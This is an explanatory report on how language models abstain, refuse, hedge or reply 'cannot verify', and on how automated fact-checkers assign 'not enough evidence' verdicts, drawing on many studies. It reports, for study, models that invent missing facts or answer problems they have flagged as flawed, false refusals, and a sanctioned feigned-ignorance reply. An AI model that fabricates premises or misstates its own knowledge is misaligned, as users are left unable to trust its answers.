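# How language models say they cannot verify a claim, and how people take it

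## What a model does when it declines to answer

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text how to produce more of it. It can produce a fluent answer to nearly any question, even without a good basis for the answer, so developers try to make it decline some questions. It can decline in many ways, and the wording matters because it affects what the model is committed to.

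Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a certain senator went into hospital last Tuesday. The chatbot might reply "Yes, she did", "I think so, but I'm not certain", "That is false", "I can't verify that", or "I can't help with that". The last three replies mean different things, though a hurried reader could take them all as a kind of no. "That is false" is as much an answer as "Yes, she did", and it is wrong if the senator did go. "I can't verify that" is a claim only about the chatbot's own position, not about the senator. "I can't help with that" doesn't even indicate whether the chatbot has the information.

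"I can't verify that" is an *abstention*, a reply that withholds an answer because the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable one. If a chatbot replies "I can't help with that" because its developers want it to keep people's medical affairs private, the reply is a *safety refusal*. The model declines because answering would be harmful or against the rules, regardless of what it knows. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, and they stress that a model may refuse on safety grounds to do something it is capable of doing.

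A *hedged answer* gives an answer and marks it as uncertain, as in "I think so, but I'm not certain". In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, the choice between hedging and abstaining depends on whether the model has a leading guess. Without one, it should use phrases like "I don't know". If it has a guess that could well be wrong, it should use phrases like "I think" or "It might be". OpenAI also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Because abstaining ranks between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one, the better policy depends on how often the model's guesses are right. The ranking alone doesn't establish how often they must be right for hedging to be better, because it doesn't specify how much better each result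 is than the next.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a framework for how AI systems should behave, and actual models may fall short of it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### The same words for different reasons

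An abstention and a safety refusal differ in the reason for withholding an answer, but replies often leave that reason out. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions from shared templates. One template asks how to find a given person's phone number. If the person is fictional, there is no number to find, and if the person is real and the number is private, the model should not help find it. Models tend to give much the same reply to both kinds of question, even though the reasons for declining are unrelated.

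*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) classifies the refusals in the datasets that developers use to train models, and its main division is between "cannot" and "should not". A "should not" refusal might be based on the law. The "cannot" group includes invalid premises, missing information and lack of means, as when someone sends a sound recording to a model that handles only text, so it is wider than abstention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, look instead at the reason a model states, which may be a lack of capability, its developer's policies or the wrongness of the request. Some refusals, such as "I can't help with that" on its own, give no reason.

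Models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, so Li and colleagues judge compliance by what the model delivers. OpenAI gives an example of this kind of reply as one to avoid. A user who wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre asks for its volume. The reply declines to help with bombs, then calculates the volume of a sphere of that radius in case the user was only curious about spheres.

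A model can also present a safety refusal as a lack of knowledge, and OpenAI asks for this in one case. A user tries to learn whether certain chemicals make a weapon by asking if the model knows of any application that combines them in a given order. The approved reply is that the model isn't aware of one. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission and expects such cases to be extremely rare. Anyone who classifies replies by wording alone will mistake this one for an abstention.

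### What a model answers from

Some answers come from what a model learned in training, when developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The parameters don't contain pages the model can look up, so it can recall a fact only if the training text left enough of a trace in them. OpenAI gives two examples involving MD5, a standard procedure that turns any piece of text into a 32-character code. The code for "hello" appears in programming tutorials all over the web, so a model can reproduce it from memory. The code for "gremlin" doesn't, so the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes such codes. Anyone with a computer can get either code in a second, so the two questions differ only in what the training text happened to contain.

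That text also ends at the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contain nothing. If the cutoff fell months ago, a model working from memory has no trace of last Tuesday, whether or not the senator went into hospital, so its "I can't verify that" is no evidence either way. For events before the cutoff, the lack of a trace can be some evidence that the reported event didn't happen, though how much depends on the event. A war would have left thousands of pages, while a senator's overnight stay might have left one short news item that the model never absorbed.

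The cutoff also affects the answers a model gives. A model asked for the population of Paraguay might reply from memory with 6,109,644, the figure from the 2022 census. OpenAI counts that as a fault because the model presents a probably outdated figure as current. In the reply OpenAI approves, the model searches the web first and finds an estimate of about 6.97 million for January 2025.

In *retrieval*, the chatbot searches the web or a fixed collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from them. Here "I can't verify that" means that nothing in those passages settles the matter. The event may not have happened, or no one may have reported it yet. The search may also have used poor terms, or the collection may never have held the right document. The user can at least repeat the search and see, which isn't possible with a model's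 memory.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, gives two examples of retrieved text that doesn't answer the question. One asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004 and supplies a passage about a move to Holyrood, a similarly spelled place in Edinburgh. The other asks how many stamps the Soviet Union produced in 1938 and supplies the Wikipedia page on Soviet postage stamps, which is about the right subject but doesn't contain the number. A model that declines the second question can report that this page lacks the number, but it has little evidence about the stamps themselves.

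Even when a model has plenty of material, retrieved text can also conflict with other text or with the model's memory. In a third example, the passage credits Brazil with the most football World Cups and then calls Germany the most successful national team, while the model's memory, as of April 2023, supports Brazil.

A chatbot may reply "I can't verify that" after searching and finding nothing, or without searching at all. The user has to know what the chatbot checked to judge how informative the reply is.

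### Reasons to abstain, and degrees of it

In their survey, Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into three groups. The first is problems with the query, which may be incomplete, like "What causes the symptoms?", or impossible to answer, like a question about the fastest form of transport in 2050. This group also includes the cases of irrelevant, insufficient and conflicting text. The second is limits of the model, which may have low confidence or a high chance of error even when the question is sound. Their examples are the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom a model may have seen little, and a long calculation of a planet's radius. The third is conflicts between answering and human values such as safety, privacy and fairness. They also include in this group questions that treat the model as a person, such as whether it can promise to keep a secret.

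*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) still uses this scheme and illustrates it with pairs of nearly identical requests. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock is paired with a harmless request for a weekly meal plan. To illustrate the limits of a model's knowledge, the paper pairs the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel it treats as nonexistent.

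That last pair doesn't fit the scheme neatly. If a novel doesn't exist, nobody can name its author, so the question seems to be at fault. But a model working from memory may be unable to tell a non-existent novel from an obscure one that its training text never mentioned, since it has nothing to recall about either. "I don't know that novel" is true in both cases, but "There is no such novel" is false if the novel is merely obscure.

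The survey also states the scheme formally. Take a question *x* and a draft answer *y*. Three scores run from 0 to 1: *a* for how far the question can be answered, *c* for the model's confidence in the draft, and *h* for how well the question and the draft fit human values. The degree of abstention, *r*, also runs from 0 to 1:

- *r* = 1, and the system withholds the answer, if any of the three scores is 0;
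- *r* = 0, and the system returns *y*, if all three scores are 1;
- *r* = *M*(*a*, *c*, *h*) in every other case, where *M* is a rule that the system's designer picks.

Wen and colleagues mention weighted averaging as one possible *M*. Because *r* has to fall as the scores rise, *M* can't be a plain average, which would make a more confident model abstain more. Suppose the question about the senator scores 1 for *a*, 1 for *h* and 0.4 for *c*. One minus the average gives *r* = 0.2, so the system mostly answers, while one minus the lowest score gives 0.6, so it mostly abstains. Averaging lets two high scores offset a low one. With *c* at 0.01, it gives an *r* of about 0.33, but *r* jumps to 1 when *c* reaches 0. The 2024 preprint of *Know Your Limits* had a simpler rule, under which the system abstains completely if any score drops below its own threshold.

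The graded version allows for both full and partial abstention. In a *full abstention* the model gives no answer. In a *partial abstention* it declines and offers an answer in the same reply, as in the survey's example, "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". Wen and colleagues treat ignoring the question, or answering a different one without saying so, as a failure to follow instructions rather than as abstention.

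The survey lists five types of expression. The model may state that it cannot assist, refute the query, or present several views without preferring one. It may also identify a risk in the question and answer cautiously, with a disclaimer, or decline to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty.

This definition of abstention is very broad, since it includes safety refusals and many replies that do give an answer. From here on, "abstention" means only that a model withholds an answer because it lacks a sufficient basis for one. A reply that offers a guess, however reluctantly, is a hedged answer, including the survey's "I suppose". Partial abstention means answering one part of a question and declining another, as in "She missed Tuesday's vote, but I can't verify that she was in hospital."

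Whether refuting the query counts as abstaining depends on the question. If someone asks *which* hospital the senator went to, "She didn't go to hospital" doesn't name one, and many researchers count it as an abstention. If someone asks *whether* she went, the same sentence is an answer. It can be false in either case. Lim and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to push it towards abstaining, then asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The model replied that there was no record of any such person. This has the form of an abstention but makes a false claim, because the answer is Cleopatra. When they pushed the model towards safety refusal instead, it replied "I can't provide information on that," which is useless but makes no claim about history.

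### Four outcomes

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model should have answered and whether it did. OpenAI's two MD5 questions serve as examples for the rows, assuming the model has no tool for computing the codes.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It should answer (the code for "hello") | Rightly answered | False refusal |
| It should decline (the code for "gremlin") | Missed abstention | Rightly declined |

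A *false refusal*, also called false abstention or over-refusal, is declining a question that the model should have answered. A *missed abstention*, which some papers call a false answer or a false commitment, is answering a question that the model should have declined. "Rightly answered" means only that the model was right to try. The answer may still be wrong, so Wen and colleagues split this cell into correct and incorrect answers before computing any scores.

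Whether a model should decline a question depends on the particular system and what it can consult, so the rows are less fixed than they look. If the model has a tool that computes MD5 hashes, the question about "gremlin" moves up a row. The question about the senator also moves up once a chatbot can search the news.

It also depends on what counts as a good enough answer. OpenAI gives an example close to the senator's case, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another and neither company has confirmed anything. The approved reply passes on what reports suggest and adds that there is no official confirmation. OpenAI rejects a reply that only calls the matter speculation. By that standard, declining because a claim is unconfirmed can be a false refusal if the model could have passed on the reports and marked them as unconfirmed.

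A model that declines to answer may also need to take a step toward finding the answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should reply that it can't make out the label and ask for the name of the drug. Replying "I can't answer that" is a fault, and so is guessing that it looks like ibuprofen. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that an abstention should lead to a question for the user or a further search.

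The term "false negative" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Researchers who study abstention often treat abstaining as the event to detect, so they use the term when a model answers but should have declined. Researchers who study fact-checking want to detect true claims, so they use it when a system responds to a true claim with "cannot verify" or "false". Suppose a senator did go into hospital, and a chatbot with an old training cutoff and no search responds to that claim with "I can't verify that". Fact-checking researchers would count the reply as a false negative, although abstention researchers would count it as correct.

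From here on, this report calls the second kind of error a *failure to confirm* rather than a "false negative." It differs from a false refusal because a model can fail to confirm a true claim and still be right to decline, as the chatbot with the old cutoff was.

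## What "cannot verify" claims, and how it differs from "unanswerable" and "false"

The chatbot with the old cutoff was right to reply "I can't verify that" to a true claim about a senator, because the reply was only about the chatbot's evidence. Several other replies sound similar but are about something else, and asking what would make each one wrong helps to tell them apart.

| Reply | What it is about | What would make it wrong |
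|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The speaker | The speaker does know |
| "I could not verify this" | One search and the evidence it turned up | There was no search, or it turned up evidence that confirms the claim |
| "This is unverifiable" | All the evidence available to the speaker | Some of that evidence would settle the matter, even if nobody has looked at it |
| "That question is unanswerable" | The question | The question has a correct answer as asked |
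| "That is false" | The world | The claim is true |

"This is unverifiable" is a much stronger statement than "I could not verify this", because it means that no search the speaker could have made would have verified the claim. A chatbot that replies "This is unverifiable" after one failed search has gone beyond its evidence. "I could not verify this" is easier to get right, but it is untrue if the chatbot never looked.

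The word "verify" is also ambiguous. In everyday English, to verify a claim is to show that it is true. If a chatbot found proof that the senator spent all of Tuesday at work, it could correctly say that it could not verify her hospital stay, and the user would not know that it had found anything. "I found nothing either way" is clearer because a chatbot that had found such proof could not truthfully say it.

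### Hard cases

Suppose someone asks which hospital the senator went to on Tuesday, when she actually stayed at home. The question has a false premise, so it has no correct answer and "unanswerable" is accurate. "I don't know which hospital" is also true, but it suggests she went to one. Only the premise is "false", and a chatbot needs evidence that she stayed at home before it can call the premise false.

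Now suppose she did go, and the chatbot consults a collection of newspaper articles that never mentions it. The chatbot would be right to say "I could not verify this" and wrong to say "That is false." "This is unverifiable" would be right if the collection is all the chatbot can consult, but wrong if it could also have searched the web and found the story there.

Sources may also conflict. If one newspaper reports that she went into hospital and another quotes her office denying it, "I found no evidence" is wrong. "I could not verify this" is true but leaves out the most useful information, which is that there are two accounts and who gave each.

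If a user asks a chatbot what a woman's private diagnosis was, the question has an answer, and her doctors know it, so "unanswerable" is the wrong word. A member of the public could correctly call the diagnosis unverifiable, but one of her doctors could not. If the chatbot has found her leaked medical record, saying "I could not verify this" to protect her privacy would be untrue. It should decline on privacy grounds instead.

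The hardest case is a future event, such as whether she will be back at work by June. Nothing available today settles it, so it is unverifiable for now. Whether it is also unanswerable is less clear. Philosophers disagree about whether statements about the future are already true or false, and Wen and colleagues, in their survey, count a question about transport in 2050 as impossible to answer. But a chatbot can give a useful hedged answer, such as "probably", and anyone will be able to check it by the end of June.

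### From "I found no evidence" to "it is false"

People and programs often conclude that a claim is false because a search found nothing. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. I searched and found no evidence that the senator was in hospital on Tuesday.
2. Therefore, she was not in hospital on Tuesday.

This is invalid, since she may have been in hospital without leaving anything for the search to find. An extra premise makes it valid:

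1. If she had been in hospital on Tuesday, my search would have found evidence of it.
2. My search found no evidence of it.
3. Therefore, she was not in hospital on Tuesday.

The added premise, here called the *detection premise*, holds only if the hospital stay left a record, the record is in the place searched, the search picks it out, and whoever reads it recognises it as evidence.

The detection premise holds when the record is complete. For example, an official roll call lists everyone who voted, so if the senator's name isn't on Tuesday's, she didn't vote that day. A similar check couldn't rule out that she spent Tuesday in hospital, because there is no public list of everyone who did.

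Many claims about what a document contains can be shown to be false by reading the document. If someone claims that a study reports a cure, and a careful reading of the whole study finds none, the claim about the study is false, though the cure might still work. Language models may struggle with such cases. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested three models on 84 false claims from MissciPlus, a dataset in which each claim cites a real study and misrepresents it. The models were given the study and asked for a verdict of "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". With the full study, GPT-5 answered "incorrect" 33% of the time when the prompt was short and 75% of the time when it was detailed. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than 45% in any setting. One possible reason is that a study can fail to show what a claim says it shows without ruling out that the claim is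 true. A model that checks only whether the study contradicts the claim will then miss the misrepresentation.

In most cases the detection premise is neither certain nor hopeless, and an empty search should lower one's confidence by some amount. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find evidence if the claim were true. Assume for simplicity that the search never finds evidence for a false claim. After an empty search, the probability that the claim is true is

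*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose the claim was as likely to be true as false before the search. If *d* is 0.95, an empty search lowers the probability that it's true from 0.5 to about 0.05. If *d* is 0.2, the probability only drops to about 0.44. If *d* is zero, the probability doesn't change, as when a chatbot relying on memory denies news from after its knowledge cutoff. So absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever *d* is above zero, despite the saying, but it can be very weak evidence.

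*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tests a cautious program that tries to trace each number in papers written by AI research agents to the experiment that produced it, using the agent's own files. The program certified about a quarter of the numbers, and human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But the annotators could also trace most of the numbers it had not certified, 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so taking "not verified" to mean "unsupported" would have been wrong more often than right.

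### The verdicts of automated fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers use labels for some of these distinctions. A typical system searches for passages about a claim, and a language model, the *judge*, reads them and returns a verdict. The verdict is "supported" if the passages back the claim, "refuted" if they contradict it, and "not enough evidence" if they do neither. FEVER, a widely used dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, has these three labels. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated, adds a fourth for conflicting evidence.

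A "refuted" verdict is close to "false", though the evidence behind it can be wrong. A "not enough evidence" verdict is close to "I could not verify this". A true claim can correctly receive this verdict, regardless of what readers then believe about the claim.

A judge may still treat a claim as contradicted when the source doesn't mention it. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) designed a rule to prevent this in *LLMpedia*. They had models from three families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked samples against Wikipedia and other vetted websites. A judge model extracted up to ten simple claims from each article and compared them with evidence the system retrieved using only the name of the article's subject.

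If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is "insufficient", LLMpedia's name for not enough evidence. The judge may return "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. The prompt gives the example of a claim that a school dates from 1920. Evidence that it dates from 1850 refutes the claim, while evidence that the school is in Paris and offers art programs is insufficient.

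Saeed and Razniewski explain that without the rule, a naive judge treats evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it. This would inflate the number of false claims and hide the difference between errors and gaps in knowledge. Even with the rule in the prompt, the judge sometimes returned "refuted" with an explanation that the evidence did not mention the matter. A program changed these verdicts to "insufficient", which affected 2.3% of the initial refutations. A human annotator who checked a sample against Wikipedia agreed with 94% of the judge's "insufficient" verdicts but only 82% of its "refuted" ones.

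The share of claims judged false depends heavily on whether missing evidence counts as refutation. Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 articles written by the model gpt-5-mini, and Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of them. On average, 68.4% of the claims in these articles were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. Counting the claims with insufficient evidence as refuted would have raised the share of false claims to almost 32%.

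The rule can produce a wrong verdict. If a complete roll call omits the senator's name, it refutes the claim that she voted, but a judge following the rule would call the evidence insufficient. Encyclopedia articles are rarely this complete, and the judge has no good way to estimate *d* for each claim, so the rule probably does little harm here.

Saeed and Razniewski are less careful about the opposite inference. They built their collection by starting with one article and following its links outwards. Six links out, where subjects tend to be more obscure, 43% of claims had insufficient evidence, but still only 1% were refuted. They conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about these subjects, and that the evaluation just can't check what the model knows. But finding no evidence against a claim doesn't show that it is true. Wikipedia is unlikely to contain a sentence that contradicts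 an invented detail about a minor figure. If the judge's verdicts are right, the results for the 567 articles show only that between 68% and 99% of the claims are true.

### Why systems rarely get the undecided verdicts right

AVeriTeC is also the basis of a shared task, a contest in which teams build systems for the same data. A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is correct and the evidence it retrieved is good enough. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first contest had 21 submissions and the best scored 63%.

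The second contest allowed only open models and gave them less than a minute per claim, according to one competing team's paper, *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). The organizers also changed how they scored the evidence. The winner scored 33.17%, as Akhtar, Aly and colleagues report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025). Because the rules and the scoring had changed, the lower score doesn't mean that systems had become worse.

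The results for the two undecided verdicts were far lower. No system in the second contest scored above 0.1 on the claims with not enough evidence or conflicting evidence, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*

Part of the explanation is probably that these claims are rare. Pavlíček and colleagues drew 100 claims from AVeriTeC in roughly the dataset's proportions. The correct verdict was "refuted" for 66 claims, "supported" for 21, "not enough evidence" for 7 and "conflicting evidence" for 6. A program that always answered "refuted" would get 66% of the verdicts right, so a team loses little by neglecting the other labels.

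In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four datasets and found the same tendency. On AVeriTeC, where nearly 60% of the training claims are labelled "refuted", models returned that verdict too often, and several never returned "conflicting evidence". On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, Llama 3.1-70B returned "refuted" for over 85% of the claims, although this was the correct verdict for less than 20%.

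This doesn't show that models in general lean towards "refuted". "Supported" is the most common label in ClimateFEVER, and models mostly overused it instead. Models can also learn to give the not-enough-evidence verdict when they see enough examples. That label is common in ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts, and models trained on ClimateCheck predicted it much more reliably. Llama wasn't trained on ClimateFEVER, so it couldn't have picked up a preference for one label that way, and its results there need another explanation.

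Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. Usmanova and colleagues found that the line between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" was unclear in all four datasets. They had two language models review 40 sampled mistakes, and both attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. Accuracy also improved with better evidence, rising by 14 to 22 percentage points for two Llama models when the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with the ones human annotators had chosen.

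### Abstentions by the judge and by the rules

When a fact-checking system returns "not enough evidence", it may have failed to find the evidence or failed to use evidence it found. Pavlíček and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by recording each step. They used 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to be difficult. They first had the system search small collections of only annotator-chosen passages, to make the evidence easy to find.

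The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. It read up to eight passages, assessed whether each one supported or refuted the claim, and returned a verdict. A program then checked this reply against a set of rules and replaced the verdict with "not enough evidence" if it broke any of them. One rule, for example, requires that the judge found at least one passage that agreed with its verdict.

The system returned "not enough evidence" for 34 claims whose correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". For 33 of these, the judge had all the annotated evidence. It abstained on 15 of the 33 and reached a verdict on the other 18, but a rule changed those 18 verdicts to "not enough evidence".

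The judge's own abstentions seem to come from a stricter standard of proof than the annotators'. For example, a passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science fiction film, but the judge did not accept this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. In four cases the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as refutation, but the judge's objection was that the passages didn't address the event itself. That objection is strictly valid, since a satirical site can describe something that really happened. Pavlíček and colleagues treat the choice of standard as a question of policy. They had an AI model, Claude, propose these finer categories after the fact, so the categories are less secure than the split between 15 and 18.

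The overrides had other causes. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the contradiction, but the program could only abstain. In all five cases like this, the judge's assessments of the passages indicated the correct verdict.

The most damaging rule required an extra check on who had said what whenever a claim contained a word like "said" or "declared". The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this check because the program mistook "states" for a verb. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On AVeriTeC, the rules together lowered correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the rules, because a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage is of little use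 to a reader. They recommend recording the verdict both before and after the rules apply.

With other models, the judge's own tendency to abstain mattered more. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical passages for 215 claims whose correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". Between 17 and 82 of these claims ended as "not enough evidence", depending on the judge. Of the 476 such verdicts across all ten judges, 391 came from the judge itself. Nobody had checked whether the passages contained enough evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

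The system had the opposite problem when it searched all of Wikipedia. On FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims labeled "not enough evidence", its correct verdicts fell from 49 out of 65 to 14. Almost all of the new mistakes were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The small collections often had nothing on the subject of these claims, and the judge abstained. Once it had related passages to read, it usually decided. Some of these decisions may have been correct, because "not enough evidence" means that human annotators searched and found nothing, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether they were.

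The full search also gives a rough idea of how often the detection premise holds. For the other 128 Wikipedia claims, the evidence was certainly in the collection, and a single search found all of it for 109 (85%). For AVeriTeC, the collection contained every page the annotators cited for only 39 of 99 claims, and the search found all of those pages for only six. Other pages may have provided equally good evidence, so the AVeriTeC result probably understates *d*. Still, an empty search means much less for a claim from the news than for one from Wikipedia.

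These results cover one system, whose developers had worked with all 293 claims while building it. The judge was also somewhat unstable, changing 20 of its 293 verdicts in a second run on the small collections with identical inputs.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group and also from November 2026, tested whether larger models make better judges. It removed the search and used 300 AVeriTeC claims, of which 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 had not enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence. For each claim, the judge read the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims.

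The small Qwen model was right on 186 claims, and a version three times its size was right on only 156. The larger model returned "not enough evidence" for 151 claims, and the smaller one did so for 93. On its remaining claims, the larger model was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller one.

One claim was that two named men were jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model's output was "supported", while the larger model's was that it couldn't fully verify the claim without the names. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed its instructions better, but the annotators had labeled the claim "supported". The group had developed the prompt with the smaller model, and a different prompt might have eliminated the difference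 between the two models.

Pavlíček and colleagues then removed the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims, so a judge should normally abstain. The smaller model still decided on 43 of the 300 claims and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the correct label, perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or because the model had memorized the answer, so not all of them were cases where the model should have abstained. The larger model decided less often both with and without the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models did not really distinguish having the evidence from lacking it, and differed mainly in how often they decided.

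They also tested a procedure that gives several models different roles. Two models propose quotations for or against the claim, an auditor model judges what each quotation shows, and a program works out the verdict. In one test without the annotators' evidence, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing models quoted it as evidence against the claim, the auditor agreed, and the program returned "refuted".

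In a test where the models had the evidence, a rule caused the opposite error. The claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the annotators' evidence put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Both proposing models quoted these figures and concluded that the claim was false, and the auditor agreed. But the program had a rule that a claim must state the period for any comparison of numbers, and this claim didn't, so the program recorded an abstention.

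## What leads a model to decline

In the Kenya example, a program recorded the abstention even though the models had reached a verdict. A chatbot without such a program has to write "I don't know" itself. That reply can be right by luck, as it sometimes would be if the model declined every tenth question. For it to be justified, three things must happen:

1. The model registers that it lacks an answer, which means that its internal activity differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't.
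2. This difference affects whether the model answers or declines.
3. The decision reaches the words, so that the reply actually declines.

A failure at any step can lead to the same confident wrong answer, but the remedy depends on which step failed. A model that doesn't detect that it lacks information has to learn to do so, while one that detects this and answers anyway only has to learn to decline.

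### Confidence as a cause of abstention

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If the reply must be a single digit choosing one of four options, the probability of the chosen digit can be used to measure the model's confidence. This probability often predicts whether the answer is right, but that doesn't show that the model uses it to decide anything.

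Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does. They took 1,000 hard factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each one four possible answers. The experiment had four phases:

- **Phase 1:** The model had to pick one of the four answers. This measured its confidence before it had any chance to abstain.
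- **Phase 2:** The same questions had a fifth option, to be used if no answer was clearly correct.
- **Phase 3:** The researchers altered the model's internal activity while it answered.
- **Phase 4:** The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%.

Most of the results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It got 63.7% of the questions right in Phase 1 and abstained on 56.6% of them in Phase 2. A rise of ten percentage points in its Phase 1 confidence about a question lowered its chance of abstaining in Phase 2 by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of the other factors Kumaran and colleagues considered, which were the difficulty of the question, how easily a search could find relevant material, and the topic and wording.

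Still, confidence only partly determined which questions the model declined. In a separate set of questions, when a right answer from GPT-4o was paired with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 90% of the time. If it had declined the 56.6% of questions on which it was least confident, more than 80% of its remaining answers should have been right, but only 69.1% of the answers it gave were. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

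In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention or is only correlated with it. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, because outsiders can't alter the internals of GPT-4o. They recorded the model's activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, and calculated the average difference. They then used a technique called *steering*, adding this difference to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

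The effect is very large, but it's less certain that confidence in the answer produced it. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the fifth option, which was to abstain. The difference they extracted may therefore include a plain inclination to pick the fifth option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between the fifth option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of picking the fifth option, so this analysis doesn't fully answer the objection.

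In Phase 4, GPT-4o's confidence and the stated threshold had about equal effects on whether it abstained. But the model was more cautious than its instructions required. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time even though the threshold was only 46%.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence by showing the model its own answer and asking it to rate it on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even so, they improved predictions of when each of the four models analysed would abstain. A model's decision to decline therefore depends partly on a self-assessment that is a relatively poor guide to whether its answer is wrong.

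The four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions in Phase 2. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, and the researchers left it out of the analysis, so their conclusion applies to models that abstain regularly.

### Registering the problem and answering anyway

A model that decides to decline may fail to say so when it writes freely, though this can hardly happen when the whole reply is one digit. The failure is easier to see in reasoning models because they write out long working before they answer.

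*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open reasoning models on maths problems that have no solution as asked, for example because a key condition is missing. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to any such problem and explain why. The best of the five, Qwen3-14B, did so for 54% of the problems, and the worst, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for 17%.

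The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information. One model, for example, made up a $9.99 handling charge to calculate a shopper's savings on an appliance. At other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. When one problem used the symbol ⊗ for an operation without defining it, a model wrote in its reasoning that the problem might lack information, but it kept looking for a solution and never finished.

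To test whether the models had recognized that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted them partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had gone in circles, it replied "I don't know" to at least one interruption. They also asked the models why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right explanation. Neither test is conclusive, because repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know", and asking why a problem is unanswerable tells the model that it is.

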